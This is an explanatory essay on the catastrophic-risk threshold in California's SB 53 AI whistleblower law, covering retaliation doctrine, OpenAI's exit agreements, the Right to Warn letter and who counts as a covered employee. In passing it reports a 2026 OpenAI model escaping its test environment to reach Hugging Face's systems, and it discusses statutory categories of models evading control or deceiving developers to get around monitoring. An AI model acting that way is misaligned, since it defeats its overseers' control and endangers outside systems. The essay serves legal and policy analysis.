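# Catastrophic-risk thresholds in AI whistleblower protection laws

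## How whistleblower protection works and what it left out at AI companies

A whistleblower is usually understood to be an employee who reports an employer's misconduct or illegal activity. Whistleblower protection laws forbid the employer to punish the employee for the report. In the United States, most of these laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, but some also cover reports of dangers that break no law. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects such reports by certain employees of AI companies, and Illinois and Connecticut have followed its model. Such a report is protected only if the danger meets a stakes threshold, which is a minimum level of gravity. SB 53's threshold is a "catastrophic risk", which roughly means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

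The argument for protecting AI employees who blow the whistle is that they know things outsiders do not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had requested, lists whistleblower protection among the main ways to make AI developers more transparent. It is hard to tell what a catastrophic-risk threshold adds to that protection, or takes away from it, without knowing ordinary whistleblower law.

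### At-will employment and the patchwork of exceptions

Employment in nearly every US state is at will by default, which means the employer or the employee may end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids that reason. Whistleblower laws are exceptions to this rule, so an employee fired for speaking up is protected only if an exception applies.

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers by default, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, although a state statute or judge-made doctrine may. One such doctrine lets an employee sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who writes on labor law, thinks someone fired for disclosing a serious AI risk might win on that ground, but the prospect of a lawsuit offers little reassurance to a person deciding whether to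 speak.

Congress has instead legislated industry by industry. OSHA's *Statutes* lists 25 laws with anti-retaliation provisions that the federal workplace safety agency enforces. They cover areas including railroads, pipelines, shipping containers, seamen, food, tax and securities, but none concerns AI. The Congressional Research Service's longer *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) includes two separate acts that protect people who report asbestos in schools. Technology workers have no statute of their own. *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, notes that they may be able to use another law, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud. But an engineer worried about a model would then have to present the worry as a workplace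 hazard or a fraud on shareholders.

### The parts of a retaliation claim

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Retaliation is harm an employer does to an employee because of a protected disclosure, such as dismissal, demotion or threats. To find unlawful retaliation, OSHA must establish that the employee did something the statute protects, that the employer knew or suspected it, that the employer then took adverse action, and that the protected act caused that action.

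California Labor Code *Section 1102.5* (2024) covers employees in every industry in the state, including those at AI companies. An employee may report a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The report may go to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over the employee, to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation, or to a public body that is holding an inquiry. The section does not list journalists or the general public as recipients.

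Under the reasonable belief standard, a whistleblower can be wrong and still be protected if a reasonable person in the same position could have believed the same thing. California's Section 1102.5 requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation, and OSHA treats mistaken reports under the federal laws in much the same way. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from punishing someone because it believes that person may make a disclosure.

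Employers seldom admit to retaliating, so much depends on how the employee must prove that the report led to the punishment. The leading California case involved Wallen Lawson, a territory manager for the paint manufacturer PPG. Lawson alleged that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer wanted, so that the retailer Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. He complained twice, anonymously, to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not take part. PPG investigated and told the supervisor to stop, but left him in charge of Lawson. Lawson was also missing his sales targets, and some months later PPG fired him.

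A federal trial court threw out Lawson's claim because he could not show that his poor performance was a mere pretext. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.*, Justice Kruger (2022) held for the California Supreme Court that this was the wrong test. Under a companion provision, section 1102.6, the employee need only show that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the punishment, even if the employer also had genuine reasons. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The court settled only the method of proof, not whether PPG had retaliated.

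Federal law is less uniform. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2019) lists the contributing-factor test for truck drivers, but some other statutes use a "but for" test, which requires the employee to show that the punishment would not have happened without the report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the kind of dispute in which the difference would matter. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company says it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under a contributing-factor test, the timing alone could be some evidence of retaliation, but she would still need to have made a protected disclosure.

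An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can recover damages and may recover attorney's fees, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Other statutes offer reinstatement and back pay. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, filing deadlines range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the federal Whistleblower Protection Act. The office adds that the laws generally do not cover retaliation through hostile investigations or defamation suits. Remedies can also come too late. Non-citizens make up a large share of the AI workforce, and an employer that sponsors a worker's visa can threaten to withdraw that sponsorship. *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026), published by AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, warns that court orders to prevent such harm are not consistently available, even where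 the retaliation is unlawful.

### Reporting a violation and reporting a danger

Lawson had a case to argue because the scheme he reported was, on his account, fraud. If he had reported something dangerous but not illegal, section 1102.5 would not have applied, and its generous rules on causation would not have helped him. The section protects only reports that a law has been broken, which can be called the violation route. The danger route protects reports of a danger whether or not a law has been broken.

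During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues consider a hypothetical employee who foresaw this and warned a government body, and they conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that person. A warning would be most useful before the breach, but at that stage there is only a risk, whereas afterward someone can at least look for a statute that the developer has violated.

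Other laws already include a danger route. Bullock and Arnold (2025) collect examples in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an early version of the California report. Federal employees may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Railroad workers may report a hazardous safety or security condition. An Illinois statute, in terms close to the federal ones, protects employees in any industry who report a danger. That statute is a counterexample to Sayidali and colleagues' claim that New York is the only state whose law goes beyond legal violations. The 2009 Recovery Act protects employees of private firms that received its funds if they report a substantial and specific danger related to the use of those funds. Before SB 53, California had no danger route that an ordinary employee of an AI company could use.

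One possible compromise was to protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety rules. The draft of the California report seemed to favor this approach, but Bullock and Arnold objected that it would backfire. If employees are protected only when they report a violation of internal policy, a company can reduce its exposure by writing weaker policies or none. They recommended basing protection on how serious and how likely the danger is, as existing statutes that protect reports of danger do. Their objection is a good one, but it leaves open how serious the danger must be.

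### OpenAI's exit agreements

In the spring of 2024, people began to ask publicly whether any of this mattered in practice. Daniel Kokotajlo had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence, and then declined to sign the standard exit papers.

Under the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) gave departing staff, employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, a stake in the company they had already earned. The release barred them from disparaging OpenAI to any third party and required them to keep its terms secret. If OpenAI established a breach, it could take the equity back. Kelsey Piper, who broke the story for Vox in May 2024, reported that the ban on criticism lasted for life and that even acknowledging the agreement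 violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

Kokotajlo put his stake at about $1.7 million in a New York Times interview republished by the NZ Herald, while TIME put it at about $2 million. It was roughly 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Even after refusing to sign, he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

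The release contained an exception that let signers give information to any state or federal agency and take part in its investigations. But they gave up, as far as the law allows, their existing claims for whistleblower retaliation and any money an agency might recover on their behalf. On paper, signers could still go to the government but not to the public. Section 1102.5 likewise protects reports to agencies but not to the public. The exception was of little use to someone worried about a future danger that no agency had rules about. Some OpenAI whistleblowers thought it inadequate even for reports to agencies. In July 2024 they complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally kept employees from warning regulators. The commission has not disclosed any action on the complaint.

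OpenAI backed down within days of the Vox report. It told former employees that it had never cancelled vested units and never would, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the obligation was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Anthropic, a rival developer, dropped similar terms from its severance agreements that summer. Publicity brought about these changes without action by a court or regulator, so other companies could still adopt the same terms.

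### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems, but have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, only weak duties to inform governments, and no duty to inform the public. They said that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking out. They considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it focuses on lawbreaking,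 and many of the dangers that concerned them were "not yet regulated".

The signatories addressed their requests to the companies, not to legislators. They asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to use vested equity to punish such criticism. They also asked for an anonymous process through which current and former staff could raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. Staff should be able to raise these concerns in public too, as long as they protect trade secrets. The most far-reaching request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first.

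OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. A company-run hotline gives employees a way to report concerns, but the signatories were also asking for protection for those who did.

The letter does not set a threshold for how serious a risk must be. It refers to "risk-related concerns" and lists risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to human extinction. An employee worried about any of these would have qualified for protection. The controversy helped produce a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as the Institute for Law & AI recounts, and also influenced SB 53. California's legislators accepted the signatories' point that protection should not be limited to reports of illegal conduct, but they added a requirement that the risk be grave, which the signatories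 had not proposed.

### Frontier developers, safety frameworks and pause thresholds

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, such as OpenAI, also has annual revenue above $500 million. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models.

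A pause threshold is a condition, set in a safety framework or by management, at which a developer is supposed to stop or hold back the training, internal use or release of a model. For example, a framework might forbid releasing any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until the developer has safeguards that prevent it. A test result showing that ability would meet the threshold. Simpler versions require only that a committee approve a model before it is released.

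Kokotajlo has described what he believed was a breach of this simpler kind of rule. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before public release. He told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft began testing a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased. He had heard that the board had not approved the test, and he said that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft disputed this and said the tests in India had used no OpenAI model. If Kokotajlo's account is right, the companies ignored an internal safeguard, but an employee who objected would have had no obvious violation of law to report, so Section 1102.5 would probably not have protected them.

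SB 53 and the laws modeled on it are meant to help someone in this position, but only if the danger is large enough. Does this condition make employees more likely to resist when a developer reaches a pause threshold and continues anyway? And whom does it leave out, either because the danger they see is too small to qualify or because they can't yet show how large it is?

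## What California's SB 53 counts as a catastrophic risk

An employee who believes a developer has passed a pause threshold, but who cannot point to a broken law, has to fit the danger into the definition of catastrophic risk in California's *Labor Code section 1107*. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must come from what a frontier developer does with a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data. That activity must threaten to contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things the section lists.

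The number attracts most of the attention, but the other phrases exclude at least as much.

### The parts of the definition

The legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". In negligence cases, courts usually take "foreseeable" to mean that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have anticipated the harm. "Material" presumably excludes trivial risks, but the law doesn't specify a percentage.

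The developer's contribution to the harm can be early or indirect. "Development" and "use" cover a model that the company never releases, and "storage" covers a model stolen from poorly secured servers. A terrorist can carry out most of the attack, as long as the developer's own activity contributes materially to the harm.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk twice, in slightly different words. The definition in the chapter on what developers must publish and report covers only frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition in the whistleblower chapter uses "foundation model" instead, so an employee of a frontier developer may report a danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the publication rules don't cover that model.

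The law lists three kinds of conduct by a model. The first is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. Accidents don't fit this list well. Suppose a model that runs a chemical plant makes an error and kills 60 people. A human operator who made the same error would probably be guilty of involuntary manslaughter at most, which is not on the list, and the model has not evaded anyone's control.

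The legislature then excluded three kinds of risk. One is the risk from information that people can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the September analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains the reasoning. It follows the advice of Newsom's working group to concentrate on "marginal risk", which is the risk that models add to existing dangers, such as those from search engines. A model that recites a published paper on a pathogen adds no marginal risk, but one that turns scattered papers into a working protocol probably does, since nobody could have looked the protocol up.

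The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, whose Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI two months before the bill passed. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the bill's late changes, interpreted this exclusion to mean that employees have no protection when they warn that a federal agency could accidentally kill people with an AI system it cannot control. That interpretation may be right, but an employee could argue that the risk comes from a defect the developer built into the model, regardless of who uses it, and the text does not rule out that argument.

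The remaining exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. Section 1107.2 separately excludes losses in the value of equity from the property total. If a model escaped and its developer's shares lost $5 billion in value, none of that loss would count toward the $1 billion threshold.

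### More than "fifty deaths"

Descriptions of the threshold are often slightly wrong. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes it as the potential for more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Assembly committee's own synopsis is similar. Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* uses "50 or more people". PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* says the incident must be "likely" to cause over 50 deaths.

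SB 53's casualty threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. An attack that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody would meet it. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 30 deaths and 21 serious injuries would also be enough. Minor injuries don't count, although the legislature didn't define "serious." The risk must be foreseeable and material, but the disaster need not be likely.

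The Public Press made a different mistake when it reported that, apart from predictions of mass catastrophe, employees could report only "critical safety incidents" that had already killed or injured someone. SB 53 uses its list of critical safety incidents to determine, based on job duties, which employees the danger route covers. Those employees may report a risk before anyone is harmed.

### The second test

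Section 1107.1(a)(1) requires more than a risk that meets every part of section 1107(a). A covered employee, roughly one whose job includes handling such risks, must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" and that this danger results from the catastrophic risk.

The wording is close to the "substantial and specific danger" standard for federal employees, which has no minimum number of victims. SB 53 applies this danger requirement in addition to its minimum. Earlier drafts did not include the danger requirement. In July 2025 the bill still protected any employee who reported that the developer's activities "pose a catastrophic risk", and in September Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, was still describing it that way.

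The word "specific" probably excludes a general fear that advanced AI will lead to disaster. An employee would do better to name the model, the missing safeguard and how people could get hurt.

The words "public health or safety" may exclude catastrophic risks that are purely financial. Suppose a model acting alone could steal $2 billion from banks without hurting anyone. That is a catastrophic risk, because autonomous theft is on the list and the loss exceeds $1 billion, but it is much harder to call it a danger to public health or safety. A court might read the phrase broadly, since the legislature instructed courts to construe the act liberally. On a stricter reading, a risk of billion-dollar damage would meet this requirement only if the damage also endangered people, as the destruction of a power grid would.

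### Large harms and expected harms

The 50-person figure applies to how bad a disaster would be if it happened, not to its expected harm, which can be very different. Expected harm is the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

Suppose a safety researcher concludes that a model has a 90% chance of helping someone release a toxin that would kill 40 people and seriously injure nobody else. A colleague finds that another model has a 0.1% chance of helping someone release a pathogen that would kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 × 40 = 36 for the toxin and 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for the pathogen. The pathogen may still meet the definition, while the toxin doesn't at any probability, because 40 deaths is below the threshold of 50.

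Let N be the number of people whom a single incident kills or seriously injures. An expected-harm rule would depend on E[N], the average of N over all the possibilities. A risk counts under SB 53 only if P(N > 50), the probability that N exceeds 50, is high enough to be "material". This probability is zero for the toxin and 0.001 for the pathogen.

It is unclear whether a probability of 0.001 is enough to make a risk "material". In securities law, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. A California court that borrowed this approach could find a small chance of a very large disaster material. Expected harm would then matter, but only for disasters with more than 50 victims. A court could instead read "material" as requiring a minimum probability, whatever the size of the disaster,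 and 0.001 might well fall below it. The employee would also have to show reasonable cause to believe the danger is "substantial", and a judge might decide that this too depends partly on likelihood.

The toxin example is simplified. A release that kills 40 people will usually injure others, and a forecast should give a range of outcomes. A researcher whose best guess is 40 victims may also think there is a 5% chance of more than 50, and that 5% is the risk to report. The threshold is therefore easier to meet than it seems if the researcher knows to describe the worst plausible outcome. A colleague with the same evidence who reports only the best guess may get no protection.

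### Hard cases

Suppose a model gives 20 unconnected people expert help in making a nerve agent, and each of them kills ten others. One flaw in one product has caused 200 deaths, but probably in 20 separate incidents, each too small to meet SB 53's threshold. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), raises the problem of deaths spread over different times and channels. A contagious pathogen, by contrast, might kill thousands of people over many months and still count as one incident, because there was one release. The legislature did not define "incident", so lawyers could argue over whether a self-spreading cyberattack that shuts down a thousand hospitals is one incident or many.

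The phrase "arising from a single incident" comes directly after the words about property, so a court could in principle apply it to property damage alone. The Assembly committee's staff applied it to deaths and injuries as well. Their reading is better because the list of conduct is grammatically attached to the same phrase, and would not apply to deaths at all if the phrase covered only property damage.

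As LawAI points out, the definition excludes a cyberattack directed by humans, no matter how large it is. Suppose a criminal gang guides a model through an attack on hospital networks, and 200 patients die. The cyberattack clause applies only if there is no meaningful human oversight, and the gang is overseeing the attack. The model has not evaded its user's control either, since it did what its user wanted. If the gang had instead used the model to make a nerve agent, the definition would cover the case, because the weapons clause has no condition about oversight. The answer is less clear if the gang picks a target and leaves the model to do the rest. To know whether that danger qualifies, an employee would have to guess how closely a future criminal will supervise the model.

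SB 53's list includes a model evading its developer's control, whether or not the model commits a crime, but the risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached Hugging Face's systems had, on any ordinary reading, evaded its developer's control. An employee who foresaw the escape would still have had to connect it with harm on that scale.

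Harm to children from a consumer product is even further from the definition. Such harm was at issue in the January 2026 dismissal of the OpenAI safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, the company's vice president of product policy. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman had announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations. Beiermeister opposed it and, according to *OpenAI fires executive who opposed 'Adult Mode' for alleged discrimination* (Drecksler, 2026), had warned that it would harm users' well-being and children's safety.

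OpenAI fired Beiermeister after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to a Wall Street Journal story in The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*. Beiermeister calls the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI denies that the dismissal was related to any issue she had raised, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*. The published accounts do not establish who is right.

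Suppose she was right about the danger and OpenAI did fire her for objecting. SB 53, which had just taken effect, would still not have protected her warning as a report of danger, for two reasons. Sexual conversation is not help with a weapon, an autonomous crime or an escape from control, and the harm would have come to one child at a time rather than in a single incident. Either reason would be enough, even if the product harmed a million children. A court might also not accept psychological harm as "serious injury". She would have needed to rely on the law's protection for reporting violations.

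### How the figures changed

Wiener's first attempt was SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered "critical harm", which had to involve "mass casualties" or, for some kinds of harm, at least $500 million in damage. The bill did not specify how many deaths counted as mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He did not say that the threshold for harm was too high or too low.

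SB 53 introduced a numerical threshold for victims. The draft of March 27, 2025, also titled *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), protected reports of a "critical risk", which meant more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, and any cyberattack could qualify. By July 8 the term was "catastrophic risk" and the harm had to come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The Assembly committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), includes an amendment that lowers the victim threshold from 100 to 50. The staff gave no reason for the change.

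Most of the narrowing came later. By September 5, the bill had dropped the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct", limited cyberattacks to those that no human was meaningfully overseeing, and added the exclusions and the second test.

| Version of SB 53 | People killed or seriously injured | Property damage | Limit on incidents | Cyberattacks that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | None | Any |
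| July 8, 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Attacks that a model conducts or assists |
| Committee amendments, July 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Attacks that a model conducts or assists |
| September 5, 2025, and as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident | Attacks with no meaningful human oversight |

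The number of victims required fell by half, but the law became less protective against many dangers. A gang that attacks hospitals with a model's help and kills 200 people would have met the March and July definitions, but it does not meet the one that Newsom signed. The same is true of a poisoner who uses a model's advice to kill 120 people in a dozen separate attacks, because those attacks are one "course of conduct" but a dozen incidents.

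The committee's staff wrote in September that the narrowing was meant "to address opposition concerns", but did not record who had asked for which change. When the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener about the late amendments, he said he could not recall the details, and his office later declined to name the people and organizations involved.

### The case for a high bar

The committee's staff presented the high threshold as a strength. In July they wrote that it would capture "only the most dire situations", each involving an ability that had once required expert knowledge. Wiener argued in a California State Senate press release that leading AI companies and researchers acknowledge a growing risk of catastrophic damage from more powerful models. A law is easier to defend when developers already admit to the dangers it covers.

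The staff were discussing which risks should trigger duties to publish assessments and report incidents, and their reasoning fits those duties better than it fits SB 53's whistleblower protections. Publishing and reporting cost developers money, which is a reason to require them only for the worst risks. Whistleblower protections cost a company that does not retaliate little beyond giving notices and running a reporting channel. However, the March draft already required more than 100 victims even though it contained no publication duties, so the high threshold for whistleblowers was not simply carried over from those duties.

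Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, argued to the Public Press that if too many people have whistleblower protection, more of them will use it unfairly against the companies. He said developers feared losing trade secrets and being "dragged in public or in private". His argument is mainly about how many people should qualify, but a narrow list of reportable dangers also limits the number of reports. The argument is weaker than it sounds because SB 53 protects disclosures only to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to newspapers or competitors.

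The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed a separate whistleblower protection for reporting AI dangers. In a letter that the committee reprinted in September, they argued that whistleblower law works because it concerns illegal acts, which gives everyone a clear line. They called the "specific and substantial danger" test inherently subjective, since researchers who experiment with new technology may disagree about what is risky, and asked for a "brightline threshold".

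The groups had a point about the uncertainty. It is easy to tell after a disaster whether there were more than 50 victims, but an employee who wants to report a risk beforehand has to forecast the number and judge whether the chance of exceeding 50 is "material", with no guidance on either. However, the groups proposed relying on existing law, which did not cover dangers that broke no law. They also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report dangers to public health, but that act is about fraud.

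Anthropic supported SB 53. In its letter to the legislature, it described catastrophic risks as those that could contribute to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", and it counted the whistleblower protections among the bill's merits. It did not argue for setting the casualty threshold at 50 rather than another number.

### Objections to the threshold

LawAI first objects to the 50-person minimum, which it calls unprecedented. It compares this with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant harm to even one person. It also notes that under SB 53, a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to take to the government, even when a large developer is ignoring it. The example needs a small correction because serious injuries also count, so an incident that kills 49 people and seriously injures two more is large enough. The objection still holds, since no one has explained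 why a whistleblower's protection from being fired should depend on whether the risk is to more than 50 people.

LawAI also objects that it is hard to calculate whether a risk meets the threshold, particularly when the risk is new and uncertain, and worries that employees who cannot do the calculation will keep quiet. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. This overstates the burden, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe, not proof. But reasonable cause to believe that more than 50 people could die is still considerably harder to establish than reasonable cause to believe that a product is dangerous.

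The other objections concern the single-incident rule and the short list of conduct, which seem more damaging than the 50-victim threshold. Almost any scenario that fits the list, such as an engineered pathogen or a model loose on outside networks, has a plausible version with more than 50 victims, so an employee with good evidence can usually argue that the danger is large enough. The employee has no similar argument for a danger that isn't on the list. Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, who work at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, call the standard "prohibitively high" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). But their examples are biased hiring algorithms, the energy costs of data centers and harm to children's mental health, which fall outside SB 53 mainly because of the type of harm. If California lowered the number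 from 50 to one, an employee with Beiermeister's concerns would still have no danger to report under the act.

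## Who may report a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and what protection they get

Any employee of a frontier developer may safely report that the company has violated SB 53. But only covered employees, meaning those whose work concerns certain serious incidents, may safely report a danger that meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk without the company breaking any law.

### Two tiers of employees

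Labor Code section 1107.1, reproduced in full on FindLaw, protects covered employees. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for disclosing either a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's rules on what developers must publish and report. All other employees rely on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves their right to use that law to report violations of SB 53.

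The right to report violations of SB 53 is useful because the law places new duties on developers, which LawAI describes. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model. A large developer must also follow its own safety framework and may not make materially misleading statements about whether it does. An engineer who knows that a company's published safety claims are false can now report them to the state attorney general as a violation of SB 53, without having to describe them as fraud on investors.

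An ordinary employee has nothing to report if the developer has followed all these rules, even if the model is dangerous. For example, a framework might not mention some new way of misusing a model, while the developer has said nothing false about it and nobody has been hurt yet. Only a covered employee can report that danger under SB 53.

### The four critical safety incidents

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The California Legislature listed four kinds of incident:

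1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a foundation model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a foundation model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A foundation model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

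Two of these definitions contain the term "catastrophic risk", so the stakes threshold helps determine which employees may report, in addition to limiting what they may report.

An employee who tests whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves is probably not a covered employee. Such harm, like the harm Beiermeister warned of, isn't a catastrophic risk, and it doesn't involve stolen weights or, on any ordinary reading, a loss of control. If the chatbot gives this tester a working recipe for a nerve agent, the tester has better evidence of a catastrophic risk than most of the safety team, but SB 53 doesn't protect the tester for reporting it unless the developer has also broken a rule.

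However, SB 53 sets a lower threshold for who can report than for which dangers they can report. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it injures one person, and a theft of model weights counts if it causes any loss of property. A security engineer who guards against such thefts can therefore be a covered employee even if their work doesn't involve mass-casualty risks. But LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect warnings about critical safety incidents as such, even inside the company. To be protected, the engineer has to show that the theft could lead to a catastrophe.

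### Broad and narrow readings of "covered employee"

LawAI thinks that the definition could include a substantial share of a developer's staff or only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide which.

The broad reading starts from the first kind of incident, unauthorized access to model weights. Everyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing the risk of unauthorized access to the company's data, which includes the weights. The reference to property supports this reading. In the chapter on reporting incidents to the state, unauthorized access to weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The whistleblower chapter adds property, so it also covers thefts that cause only financial loss. The definition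 also requires only that an employee assess, manage or address the risk, not that this be the employee's main job.

The list of people who may receive a report also suggests that the term "covered employee" includes some people below those in charge. One entry is "another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover, or correct the reported issue". The legislature would not have needed to specify that authority if every covered employee had it.

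The argument for the narrow reading is that "responsible for" normally describes an assigned duty. An engineer who fixes a bug that might have let a thief in and a guard at the front door both reduce the risk, but few people would say that either is responsible for assessing critical safety incidents. The legislature also replaced "employee" with "covered employee" late in the process and kept a separate provision for employees who are not covered. That change would be pointless if the new term included nearly everyone.

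The best reading is probably somewhere in between, and covers employees whose assigned work involves the risk of such an incident. That would include security staff who protect model weights and people who test for dangerous capabilities or monitor models for deception. LawAI likewise thinks the language probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way. But because this is uncertain, employees deciding whether to report can't be sure they are protected.

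The developer has the first chance to say which employees are covered. It must notify covered employees of their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year, which they must acknowledge. An employee who has received the written notice has good evidence of being covered. A posted notice doesn't show who is covered, so a cautious developer may prefer it.

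### An engineer, a contractor and an evaluator

Suppose an engineer works on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and partway through a run she sees signs that the model has become much better at designing pathogens than anyone expected. She is not covered on the narrow reading, because her job is to make the model more capable. She might be covered on the broad reading if her duties include checking the model for dangerous abilities during training or securing the computers that hold its weights. If her only job is to keep the run stable and efficient, she may not be covered even on the broad reading.

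The engineer could tell a colleague on the safety team, who could then report the danger, but section 1107.1 would protect only the colleague. If the developer fired the engineer for passing on what she saw, she would have to argue that she had reasonable cause to believe it revealed a violation of law.

A contractor whom the developer hires to do red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out what harm it can do, assesses the relevant risks but isn't an employee. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch think a good lawyer could argue that the law covers certain contractors. LawAI thinks the argument could work for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract.

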